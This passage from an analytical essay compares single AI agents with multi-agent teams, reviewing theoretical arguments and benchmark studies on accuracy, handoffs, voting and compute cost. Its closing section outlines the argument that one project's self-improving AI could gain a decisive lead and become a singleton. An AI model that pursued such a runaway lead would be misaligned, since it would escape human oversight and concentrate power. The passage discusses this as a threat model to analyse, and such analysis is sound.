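If we ignore constants and set D = 50, d = 5 and K = 10, the specialists' error is 0.83 times the single learner's with a million examples and 0.24 times with a billion.

These figures are rough even under the paper's own assumptions. They don't account for the data being split among the specialists, which leaves each with only N/K examples. Correcting this raises the ratios to 1.3 and 0.38, which puts the single learner ahead at a million examples. But the formula also adds up the errors of all ten specialists, although each input goes to only one of them. Averaging the errors instead divides both ratios by ten. Neither correction matters much when N is very large, because the result then depends mainly on the difference between the exponents 1/50 and 1/5.

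### What the comparison assumes

That gap depends on an assumption about the single learner. The paper defines all the data as lying on K thin surfaces. It gives the specialists the coordinates of their surfaces in advance, but assigns the single learner the error rate for data that could lie anywhere in the space. At that rate, halving the error would take about a million billion (2^50) times as much data.

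A single network can also exploit this structure. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019) proves that the rate at which a deep network's error falls depends on d, not D. The paper defines dimension by how fast the number of boxes needed to cover the data grows as the boxes shrink. Ten five-dimensional surfaces need about ten times as many boxes as one, but the number grows at the same rate, so together they still count as five-dimensional. The theorem therefore covers the kind of data Liao and colleagues describe, as long as one smooth function can give the right answers on all the surfaces. If two tasks required different answers to the same input, a router given only the input couldn't distinguish them either.

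Nakada and Imaizumi also proved that no method, including a router with specialists, can achieve a better rate in the worst case. Specialists could still be better by a constant factor, which these formulas ignore, but their advantage wouldn't keep growing with the amount of data.

There is some evidence that language models behave this way. Havrilla and Liao (a different Liao) proved a similar result for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024). They also trained small models on three collections of text and computer code and estimated each collection's intrinsic dimension. They used these estimates to predict the exponent that describes how error falls with more data, and came within 0.02 of the observed value. Their predictions of how error falls with model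 size were less accurate. Both theorems assume that training finds the network that fits the data best, which nobody can guarantee in practice.

The Average Trap has a similar weakness. In the example with θ, the two specialists have two adjustable numbers and the single model has one. If the single model also had two, and the input identified the task, it could use one number for each task and make no errors. A mixture-of-experts model does something like this, and Liao and colleagues accept that such models fit the routing part of their theory. That part therefore gives no reason to prefer separate agents to one model with internal experts. Their data argument also assumes networks large enough to fit all their training data, and a network that fits every task at once makes no compromise on that data. They reply that the penalty remains as long as the tasks pull the parameters in conflicting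 directions. Such conflicts can slow training, but they don't prove that the finished network must be worse.

The specialists' error rate also leaves out the router's mistakes. Liao and colleagues estimate that a neural router for K specialists errs at a rate proportional to √(K/R), where R is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, and again ignoring constants, that is 10% for ten specialists and 32% for a hundred. They conclude that there is a best number of specialists, because too few can't specialise enough and too many make the router less accurate. But both parts of their formula for the total error rise with K, so as written the error is lowest with just one specialist. To get a best number above one, they would need to add the plausible assumption that dividing tasks more finely makes each of them simpler.

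Finally, the main version of the argument assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Liao and colleagues also consider partial overlap, and find that the specialists' advantage shrinks but disappears only when the overlap is complete. Their analysis leaves out the benefit of pooling data. One model can learn whatever ten tasks share from all N examples, while each specialist learns it from only a tenth of them. With d = 5, ten times as much data cuts the error by 37%. Specialists can avoid most of this loss by starting from a shared general model, as the experts in FlexOlmo did, but then they share much of their machinery.

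Liao and colleagues extend their theory to networks of agents that pass work to one another. A mistake's effect on the final result depends on how much each later agent enlarges or shrinks it, and these factors multiply along a chain. If each of five agents increases the error it receives by 50%, an early mistake grows 7.6-fold. If each agent halves the error, only 3% remains. This is a good reason to put critics and votes before important decisions. However, the theorem that such networks learn faster applies only to "well designed" ones, and Liao and colleagues attribute the failures of today's multi-agent systems to poor design. This makes the theorem hard to test, since anyone can explain away a failure as bad design.

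### Why summaries can't add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make the case for one agent. They are concerned with using a model that already exists. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C everything a single agent has in its context, and M the messages that agents in a group pass to one another. If the agents produce M from C alone, then

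I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C gives about Y. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory.

A detective who has read every witness statement can do anything that a colleague with a one-page summary can do, because the detective could write the same summary and reason from it. Similarly, when a task is split among agents, the messages they pass to each other can at best preserve the information in the full context. The lowest achievable error rate with the full context is therefore never higher than the lowest achievable with the messages.

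The argument has two conditions. The first is that the messages come from C alone, so the argument doesn't apply when an agent adds something new by searching the web or running a program, or when an agent is built on a different model, which may know things the first model doesn't. The second is that the single agent uses its context perfectly. A real language model given a hundred pages may miss a line that it would have noticed on a single page. Tran and Kiela acknowledge this. Once the single agent reads its context imperfectly, the inequality no longer determines which design is better.

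### Tests at equal token budgets

Tran and Kiela then compared the designs on questions that require several linked facts, such as where the founder of the company that made a particular film was born. They used Qwen3-30B, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, so the agents in a group had to share the allowance that a single agent could use alone.

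A sequential group came closest to matching the single agent. In this group, a planner divided the question into steps, other agents carried them out in order, and an aggregator gave the answer. In other groups, agents took different roles, debated, or answered independently before a judge chose among their answers (an ensemble). The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across all four models and two sets of questions.

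| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With a limit of 100 thinking tokens, the models could hardly reason, and most of the groups did better than the single agent. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent was three points ahead of the best group. At 10,000, most of the groups had caught up, but they used many more tokens. The single agent usually stopped well short of the limit. On the harder set of questions, Qwen3 used an average of 1,462 thinking tokens as a single agent, 4,465 in a debate and 6,230 in an ensemble.

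With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harder questions and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%, an exception that the averages don't show. Asking the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%. For both Gemini models, it is also uncertain whether the budgets were equal, because Google's software treats the limit as a guide. In one case it reported 1,687 thinking tokens, but the visible reasoning was only about 359 tokens long.

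The single agent and the group often failed on different questions. With the smaller Gemini model, only the single agent was right on 124 of 1,175 questions, and only the sequential group was right on 72. On those 72, the group had considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. On the 124, the group tended to drift from the question, and in 23 cases the right answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent lost the answer in the same way on 9 of the 72, so a lost answer doesn't always mean that a handoff went wrong.

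To test the condition about perfect use of context, Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen3's reasoning before it wrote its answer. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still outscored the sequential group, 24.3% to 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the group outscored the single agent, 22.5% to 20.0%. The group also led by about one point when they masked 70% of the words. The single agent stayed ahead when they deleted 70% of the words or added 30 irrelevant sentences.

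So the order can reverse, but only under extreme damage and by a small margin. The group may have held up because the damage apparently affected each agent's private reasoning but not the messages it passed on, which would have given the next agent a fairly clean start. Random words are also a poor imitation of what goes wrong in a long context, and irrelevant sentences, which are a better one, did not reverse the order.

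### Long contexts against handoffs

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) try to calculate when a group of agents should outperform a single agent. Their model compares the accuracy a single agent loses as its context fills up with the information a group loses whenever one agent hands over to another.

Their example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step, and succeeds only if it gets every step right. If a step fails with probability ε, its loss is g = −ln(1 − ε). Losses are convenient because they add up: a job with a total loss of G succeeds with probability e^(−G). Suppose the loss depends on the number of tokens c in the context as

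g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c.

The task description is 1,000 tokens long, and each transaction adds 400. For a single agent, the loss at step t is therefore 0.007 + 0.002t. The chance of failure is about 1% at the first step, 5% at the 22nd and 19% at the hundredth. Over 100 steps the losses add up to 10.8, so the success rate is e^(−10.8), or about 0.002%.

Now suppose a new agent takes over after every transaction, with a 300-token summary from the previous agent. The first agent's loss is 0.009. Each later agent has 1,000 + 300 + 400 = 1,700 tokens in its context, which gives a loss of 0.0105, and the handoff adds another 0.02. The total over 100 steps is 0.009 + 99 × 0.0305 ≈ 3.03, and the success rate is about 5%.

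For a job of L steps, the single agent's total loss minus that of the one-step agents is

(L − 1)(0.001L − 0.0215).

This is positive when L is greater than 21.5, so one-step agents do better from 22 steps on.

But handing over after every transaction is wasteful. If each agent does five transactions, 100 steps require only 19 handoffs. The total loss is then 1.82, and the success rate rises to 16%. Five-step agents also overtake the single agent much sooner, at eight steps.

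| Steps in the job | One agent | One-step agents | Five-step agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 52% | 52% | 68% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

For long jobs, the best number of steps per agent is √(2h/λk), where h is the loss added by each handoff, λ is the rise in loss per token of context, and k is the number of tokens each step adds. Here it is √(0.04/0.002) ≈ 4.5. The best number is higher when handoffs add more loss and lower when loss rises faster as the context grows.

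If accuracy doesn't depend on context, λ is zero and every handoff only lowers the chance of success. With a constant loss of 0.009 per step, for example, a single agent would complete 100 steps 41% of the time, while a series of agents that each take five steps would complete them 28% of the time. This is Tran and Kiela's result, reached in a different way. Their questions were short, so their single agents' accuracy probably depended little on context.

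All the agents in the example could be copies of one AI model, and a single agent that periodically wrote itself a summary and cleared its context would get the same benefit. The theoretical model therefore gives no reason to prefer separate machinery. Anchan and Sen make this point about jobs with several independent branches, where the advantage comes from managing context rather than from having more agents.

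### Repeating a step instead of dividing the job

Even the five-step agents fail at 100 steps about five times out of six. One remedy is to have several agents attempt each step and take a majority vote. If each attempt fails 5.5% of the time and the failures are independent, a vote among three fails only 0.9% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 12% of cases all the attempts succeed or fail together. A vote among three then fails 1.4% of the time, and adding more attempts cannot bring this below 0.7%.

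This helps to explain a result from Tang and colleagues, who proved in 2025 that a group's advantage over one agent grows without limit as the task gets longer. Anchan and Sen point out that the agents in this proof never hand work to each other. Several agents attempt each step, their failures are independent, and the extra attempts don't count against a budget. The theorem therefore supports repeating work rather than dividing it. On an equal budget, a vote among many agents beats one agent thinking for longer only if the voters' shared failures are rarer than the errors the single agent would make however long it thought.

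Voting can't recover information lost in a handoff. If each handoff multiplies the chance of success by e^(−0.02), a loss of about 2%, the 99 handoffs in a 100-step task limit the success rate to e^(−1.98), or about 14%, even if every step is perfect. A system of language models that completed a million-step puzzle avoided this problem by passing on the complete state of the puzzle at each handoff.

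### A model in which splitting never saves information

The ledger result depends on how the harm from a crowded context builds up. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) uses a different rule and concludes that splitting never increases the number of findings that reach the final answer. In its model, an agent that reads b findings keeps each one with probability C · b^(−δ), with C estimated at 0.57 and δ at 0.34.

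Suppose a single agent reads 100 findings and keeps about 12. If ten agents instead read ten findings each and report to an eleventh, only about 7 survive. Crowding causes exactly as much loss over two rounds of ten as in one round of a hundred, and the extra round of summaries loses more. In the ledger, by contrast, a crowded context hurts the single agent again at every step, so starting fresh helps more as the job goes on.

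He still argues that splitting the task can limit errors in the top agent's context. The top agent keeps its context throughout the job, so any error that enters stays there. With ten agents reporting to it, it reads ten summaries instead of 100 findings, which gives errors fewer chances to enter. He weighs this benefit against the lost findings and recommends two or three levels of agents.

The estimate of C probably overstates how much a summary loses. It comes from records of 550 single-result searches by AI research agents. A result counted as kept if the agent mentioned it in its next turn, which happened 57% of the time. But an agent that ignores a useless result hasn't lost anything it needed. A better estimate would count only the findings that mattered to the answer.

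### Anchan and Sen's measured test

Anchan and Sen measured both drawbacks in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model, using ledgers like the one in their example. Some transactions cancelled or released an amount from three to twelve steps earlier and identified it only by a reference number, so the model had to remember the amount or find it in its notes. A single agent failed on 2.7% of steps when its context was below 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it was above 36,000.

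To measure the loss from a handoff, they ran the first twelve transactions of 100 other ledgers, then did the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. After allowing for the difference in context length, they estimated the loss at 0.036. From these measurements, they predicted that agents doing five steps each would start to outperform a single agent at about ten steps. They then ran both systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. A run counted as a success if every step was right, not counting percentage fees, and every note passed on the balance correctly.

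| Steps | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Five-step agents, predicted | Five-step agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The five-step agents did better than the single agent at every length, and also when success required only a correct final balance. The predictions for the five-step agents are more impressive, because the measurements behind them all came from other runs. The predictions for the single agent used failure rates from the same runs they predicted, so they mainly test whether adding up the losses of separate steps works.

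All three lengths were above the predicted crossover, so the test doesn't show that a single agent does better on shorter jobs. The crossover could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 27 steps. The measured penalty for a handoff could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data don't establish that handoffs carry any penalty in this task. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after the runs were complete.

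The two systems also used different amounts of compute. Both had the same token limit per step, but the notes didn't count toward it, so at 20 steps the five-step agents generated twice as many tokens as the single agent. At 100 steps the two systems generated about the same number, but the single agent processed ten times as much input because it reread its growing context at every step.

The measured decline in accuracy may not apply to other tasks. In an earlier trial, Anchan and Sen gave the same model arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its arithmetic hardly got worse, with 5.5% of answers wrong in the shortest context and 6.0% in the longest. But the share of responses missing the line required by the answer format rose from zero to 25.5%. Splitting the task would help with that, but repeating the formatting instruction next to the question would probably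 take less compute.

The handoffs in the ledger test were also unusually easy. Each note had to include the balance, every amount still on hold and the last twelve transactions, almost exactly what the next agent could need. The designers knew the structure of the task and built the divided system around it, as with Liao and colleagues' specialists. Tran and Kiela's planner had to work out for itself how to divide each question, and its group did worse. In many real jobs nobody knows in advance which details a later agent will need, so handoffs are likely to hurt performance more than they did in the ledger test.

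## What experiments comparing one agent with several have found

Anchan and Sen tested one small model on an artificial task whose structure they knew. Other researchers have compared single agents with teams on a wider range of work, including financial analysis, software repair and customer service. The results vary greatly from task to task, and in many of the comparisons the team had more computing power than the single agent.

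### Five designs on six kinds of task

The largest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks in five arrangements. That makes 260 configurations, because Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks. The arrangements were:

- **Single:** one agent does everything.
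- **Independent:** three agents work alone, and their answers are joined together without anyone comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator gives work to three agents and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message each other.

The table shows average success rates. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent's rate, so the rise from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis is shown as +80.8%.

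| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across many web pages) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent (+1.7%) | Centralised (−19.2%) |
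| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid (−2.1%) | Independent (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid (−39.1%) | Independent (−70.0%) |

The agents' records suggest why the extremes are so far apart. A question about a merger divides naturally among several agents. One reads the news, another reads company filings, a third looks at the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent working through the same sources in order tended to cover too few of them. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The centralised team assigned the recipe research and the crafting to separate agents, and had a third check an inventory that every agent could already see. *ABSTRAL* (2026), which describes a method for designing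 teams automatically, reports a similar pattern. Its teams ran out of turns on 66% of tasks but still beat single agents where the work could be done in parallel.

Kim and colleagues say they gave every arrangement the same total of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial on average. Other figures in the paper don't fit this. Across all six benchmarks, the single agent and the centralised team succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), but the paper reports 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens for the single agent. That is possible only if the team used about three times as many tokens. The listed settings also allow a single agent 10 steps and a debating team 27. If the teams did have more computing power, their losses on planning are even more striking, but their gains on finance are less impressive.

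### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. In this equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Hence the paper's best-known rule: a team helps if a single agent succeeds less than 45% of the time and hurts if it succeeds more often.

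The threshold is much less certain than it appears, because the 0.040 could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, which would move the crossing point a long way. The evidence for the 0.236 also weakens after correcting for the similarity of results on the same benchmark. With that correction, an effect this strong would turn up by chance about one time in ten. The paper calls this saturation its most robust finding, but the coefficient that remains significant after the correction is the one for the single agent's score itself, which shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent are easier for every arrangement.

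In a separate check, the rule correctly predicted for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. But each combination had only 20 tasks, so each score could be off by about 20 points. Yang and Shi (2026) also point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that when a single agent gets lucky, its higher score leaves a smaller gain for the team. Some of the pattern would therefore appear even if ability made no difference.

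The equation as a whole has a cross-validated R² of 0.373. To calculate this, researchers fit the equation to four fifths of the configurations, predict the remaining fifth, and repeat until they have predicted them all. Then

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

A perfect equation scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores about 0. At 0.373, the typical error is √(1 − 0.373) ≈ 0.79 times the error from guessing the average, or about a fifth smaller. The variables therefore carry some information about which configurations succeed on these six benchmarks, but not enough to forecast how a particular team will do. The score also doesn't justify predictions about a new kind of task, because the configurations held back for testing came from the same six benchmarks. It doesn't show that coordination explains much either, since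 an equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents already scores 0.360.

The equation is better at ranking arrangements than at predicting scores. It correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. But when Kim and colleagues tested it on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash), it wrongly predicted every time that the hybrid team would do best. The best team was always either centralised or decentralised.

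Another widely repeated result is that errors grow 17.2-fold in independent teams and only 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. They can't be increases in the rate of wrong answers, because the single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, so its failures couldn't even double. The independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's rate, and the centralised teams failed 53.7%. So central checking roughly cancelled the harm from working in isolation, but on average it added no benefit over a single agent. The independent design was also weak, since a simple vote among the three answers might have caught some of the errors.

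### A million steps without an error

The most striking success of a divided system relies on voting. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone usually fail beyond five or six disks.

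Meyerson and colleagues gave each agent a single move. Each one received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and replied with the next move and the resulting position. Several agents answered the same question until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and the wrong votes all agree, an answer that must lead by k votes is right with probability

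1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose an agent makes a mistake once in 1,000 moves. Without voting, its chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is effectively zero. If a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, the wrong move is chosen about once in a billion times, and the whole run succeeds 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per move. The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and solved the puzzle without an error.

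Voting works only if the copies don't all fail on the same move. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled moves, no move was wrong in both. If errors were completely shared, an error rate of one per 1,000 moves would have produced about ten such cases. But in the full run, when the researchers counted overlong and badly formatted answers, more moves received two wrong votes than chance would explain. Discarding those answers removed many of the double errors, although one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

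Meyerson and colleagues describe the result as a "multi-agent advantage", a solution that no single agent could reach. That holds for a model that has to write out every move in one context without tools. As they acknowledge, a model that can run code could solve the puzzle with a few lines, but they chose the puzzle to test execution. They had also settled in advance what counts as a step, and the position of the 20 disks is all the next agent needs to know. Few real jobs have either property. The researchers have begun letting agents decide how to divide up a harder problem, the multiplication of large numbers, and they call the results promising.

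### Automated teams and an expert's plan

Automated systems have struggled to find a good way to divide a task among agents. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six frameworks that design a team of agents automatically, for instance by searching through possible workflows or training an orchestrator. They compared each framework with simply asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer.

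The fifth test was new and built to suit teams. It provides 30 days of share prices and a list of trades by several investors, and the task is to find which investor could have reached a profit target first. The work on different investors can be done in parallel. For each test, the table shows GPT-5's results with the framework that did best.

| Test | One answer | Vote of five | Best automated team | Team's cost relative to the vote |
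|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 87.1% | 87.4% | 87.0% | 0.8 |
| Very hard mathematics | 29.9% | 33.9% | 38.2% | 11 |
| Fixing software faults | 43.9% | 57.1% | 56.0% | 0.8 |
| Finding facts in many documents | 83.3% | 83.9% | 81.6% | 1.9 |
| Investors' trades | 48.5% | 57.0% | 63.0% | 1.9 |

The paper's summary, that automated teams consistently underperform voting, is a little too strong. On the mathematics, a different framework did better than the vote, scoring 37.6% for only 27% more money. But the table overstates how well teams would do in practice, because nobody knows beforehand which of the six frameworks will score highest, and a poor choice can be very expensive. On the investors' trades, one framework cost $9,239 and scored 33.8%, well below a single answer.

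Jwalapuram and colleagues then designed a team for the investors' test by hand. One agent turns the question into a structured list of investors and targets. A second kind of agent finds the relevant prices, and a third does the arithmetic. An ordinary computer program passes the work between them, handles all the investors at once and picks the winner. This system raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% to 96.5% and cost only 16% more than voting.

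This is strong evidence that a good plan can help a great deal. It's weaker evidence for using several agents, because the system also had a human expert's knowledge of the task and a program that reliably kept track of the steps. The study didn't test one agent working alone with the same plan and program, which would have shown how much the separate agents contributed.

### Team size with a single model

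Kim and colleagues mostly used teams of three or four agents. Li, Gu and colleagues varied the number from one to eight while keeping the underlying model the same (*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said before, and then the first agent gave the answer. With small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, performance fell as agents were added. With models about ten times larger, it often rose up to a point and then fell.

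A longer discussion also means a longer context, so the researchers repeated part of the experiment with filler text that kept the length constant. A 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 60.8% in abstract algebra with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. Li and colleagues conclude that coordination overhead, not context length, causes the decline. But each subject had only 17 questions, repeated three times, so these scores are 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51. A difference of four answers could easily be luck. When the researchers let the agents debate more freely, a Llama model's algebra score dropped from 75% with five agents to 50% with six, which also looks more like noise than an effect of team size. The evidence that small models don't benefit from more agents is better, because both small models showed the same result.

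### Agents that serve customers

In the tasks described so far, the agents work undisturbed. Yang and Shi instead tested six models on conversations with a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The customer reveals information gradually and may ask for things that company policy forbids. The team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that read and changed the database, and a policy adviser. Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 conversations and limited the tokens each team could write, based on how much the single agent wrote.

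The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company, and tied in the other. In the main analysis it trailed by 28 percentage points on average, with a plausible range of 12 to 44. In two combinations the single agent was weak enough for the 45% rule to predict a benefit, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent in those two combinations, and used 5.5 times as many tokens. The main reason for having a policy adviser was to reduce wrongful changes to the database, but the team didn't measurably reduce them.

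Yang and Shi report a serious flaw in the team. Its orchestrator didn't have the descriptions of the database tools, so it gave orders without the exact format they required. Of the orders to change records, the database agent carried out only about a quarter exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a repaired version but didn't run the full experiment with it. The result therefore applies to a team with a bad handoff and doesn't show that every team would fail at customer service, though a single agent avoids this mistake automatically.

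### Newer models and deployed teams

*TCSAlgBench* (September 2026) compares workflows that use GPT-5.5, a more capable model than those in the other studies, though OpenAI now has stronger ones. The benchmark has 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, and a separate checker accepts or rejects each proof. All the workflows made the same number of model calls, but those that divided the problem generated far more text per call.

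| Workflow | Solved in one run | Solved in at least one of five runs | Tokens read per run | Tokens written per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion without dividing the problem | 15.1% | 21.1% | 12.1 million | 1.0 million |
| Dividing the problem, with a search over possible divisions | 19.3% | 24.1% | 27.4 million | 3.9 million |
| Letting the agents plan the division | 18.1% | 25.4% | 60.4 million | 9.0 million |

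Dividing the problem helps when compute is measured in calls, but the advantage disappears or reverses when it is measured in tokens. Five runs of plain discussion solved 21.1% of the problems, while one run in which agents planned the division solved 18.1%. The five runs together used about as many input tokens as the single run and roughly half as many output tokens. Since a checker can recognise a valid proof, a user could run the plain workflow five times and keep any proof that passes. But over five runs each, the two workflows that divide the problem solved more than plain discussion did, so they may find some proofs that repeating plain discussion would miss.

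In 2025 Anthropic described its deployed research system, in which a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 sends out several agents running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 to search in parallel. The system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test, but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results on a web-browsing test, so much of the team's advantage may come from using more tokens. A team is still a practical way to use them, because several agents can read more material than fits in one context and can read it at the same time. According to Jwalapuram and colleagues, Anthropic later advised using teams where separate contexts, parallel work or specialisation bring a clear benefit.

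### Whether better models need teams less

Many people expect teams to help less as models improve, and Kim and colleagues' software tests show why. GPT-5 nano, a small model, fixed 5% of the faults alone and 35% in its best team, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 75% alone and 70% in its best team. Yang and Shi cite three other studies that found the same pattern. Their own experiment could neither confirm it nor rule it out, because the differences between companies and models were too large.

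Other results suggest the opposite. The expert's plan for the investors' test raised GPT-5's score by 39.5 points but raised the older GPT-4o's by less than half a point. Li and colleagues' small models didn't benefit at all from working with other agents. On BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 36% alone and 50% in its best team, although it is newer and generally more capable than the models used to derive the 45% rule.

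These findings are consistent with each other if a team helps only when its members can do the pieces reliably but can't yet do the whole task. The investors' test has six stages. If the stages failed independently and equally often, GPT-4o's 22.6% with the expert's plan would mean it got each stage right 78% of the time, and GPT-5's 96.5% would mean 99.4%. Below some level of reliability, dividing the work only adds places to fail. A team can also add little to a model that nearly always succeeds alone.

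The benefit of a team should therefore eventually disappear on any fixed test as models improve. People may still use teams, because they give better models harder jobs. A fixed benchmark can't show whether the benefit also shrinks on the hardest work models are given at the time.

### Whether copies of one model are one system

Researchers disagree about whether copies of the same model that work separately count as one agent or several. Jwalapuram and colleagues classify a system that generates five answers and takes a vote as a single agent. Kim and colleagues classify three copies working alone as a multi-agent system, and Tran and Kiela also count copies that answer separately as a group. Some of the disagreement about whether teams beat single agents is therefore about whether to attribute the gains from repetition to the single agent or the team.

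Copies of a model can be separate components when they run. Each has its own context and may have its own tools and permissions. An operator can stop one, restart it or test it alone, and the copies interact through messages that people can read. But the copies all have the same weights, so they share any flaw in the model.

Giving agents different roles can add little. In one of the frameworks that Jwalapuram and colleagues examined, four GPT-5 agents with different roles agreed unanimously and immediately in more than 90% of cases. For comparison, GPT-5 gets about 87% of the graduate-level science questions right, so four agents with independent errors would all be right only 0.87⁴ ≈ 57% of the time. Giving GPT-4o agents the roles of physicist, chemist and biologist produced slightly worse answers than calling all of them "assistant" (53.4% against 54.4%). Another framework searched for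 elaborate workflows, but in 7 of 14 cases it selected one that asked the same question three times and combined the answers.

Using different models doesn't guarantee an improvement. Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while mixed debating teams scored two points higher. Separate models also aren't always interchangeable. *Route, Communicate, and Reason* (2026) describes a system that learns how to distribute work among different expert agents. Replacing one agent without recalibrating the system cut accuracy by 18 points, and the system took more than 20 questions to recover. In Ulrich's terms, training had coupled the separate agents to the mechanism that coordinates them.

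Ten copies of an agent count as ten components when the aim is to divide up a long job, limit access to a database or switch off one worker, but they are much closer to one component when the aim is to correct a bias or get an independent second opinion.

### Teams made of general models

Almost every agent in these experiments could already plan, calculate and answer questions on many subjects before being given a role. The experiments therefore address only one part of the dispute about decomposability, whether dividing a job among such agents improves performance at a given cost. They can't show that general intelligence needs separate parts, or test whether narrow agents could become general together, because each agent already has much of the generality that the parts are supposed to produce. A team's failure also isn't evidence that narrow agents couldn't become general together, since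 copies of one model have few complementary skills to combine.

A direct test would train a collection of specialists and a single general model with the same data and computing power, then give both unfamiliar tasks that need several specialities at once. FlexOlmo's comparison of separately and jointly trained experts came closest, but it used small models, a shared public base and ordinary benchmarks. No one has run such a test at the scale of today's leading models, where training even one side would be extremely expensive.

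## From a single integrated AI to a single power in the world

Even if a single integrated system outperformed any collection of specialists, several companies could each build one, and the world might still have no singleton in Bostrom's sense. People who expect an integrated AI to lead to a single world power rely on further claims about how AI research advances and how a technical lead turns into power.

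### Five steps from architecture to a singleton

Hanson doubts the five-step argument, but describes how it usually begins in a passage quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016). A small team and its AI system start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. They find a big innovation in AI software and apply it to their own system, which sets off a rapid burst of improvement.

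| Step | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence rests on a few large insights | A simple method that works in most fields | Performance depends on thousands of small improvements |
| One project finds them first | Secrecy, or a discovery that rivals can't soon repeat | Researchers publish, change jobs or copy each other |
| Its lead grows through self-improvement | An AI that speeds up its own development more than rivals can speed up theirs | Improvements get harder to find, or rivals' AIs help them just as much |
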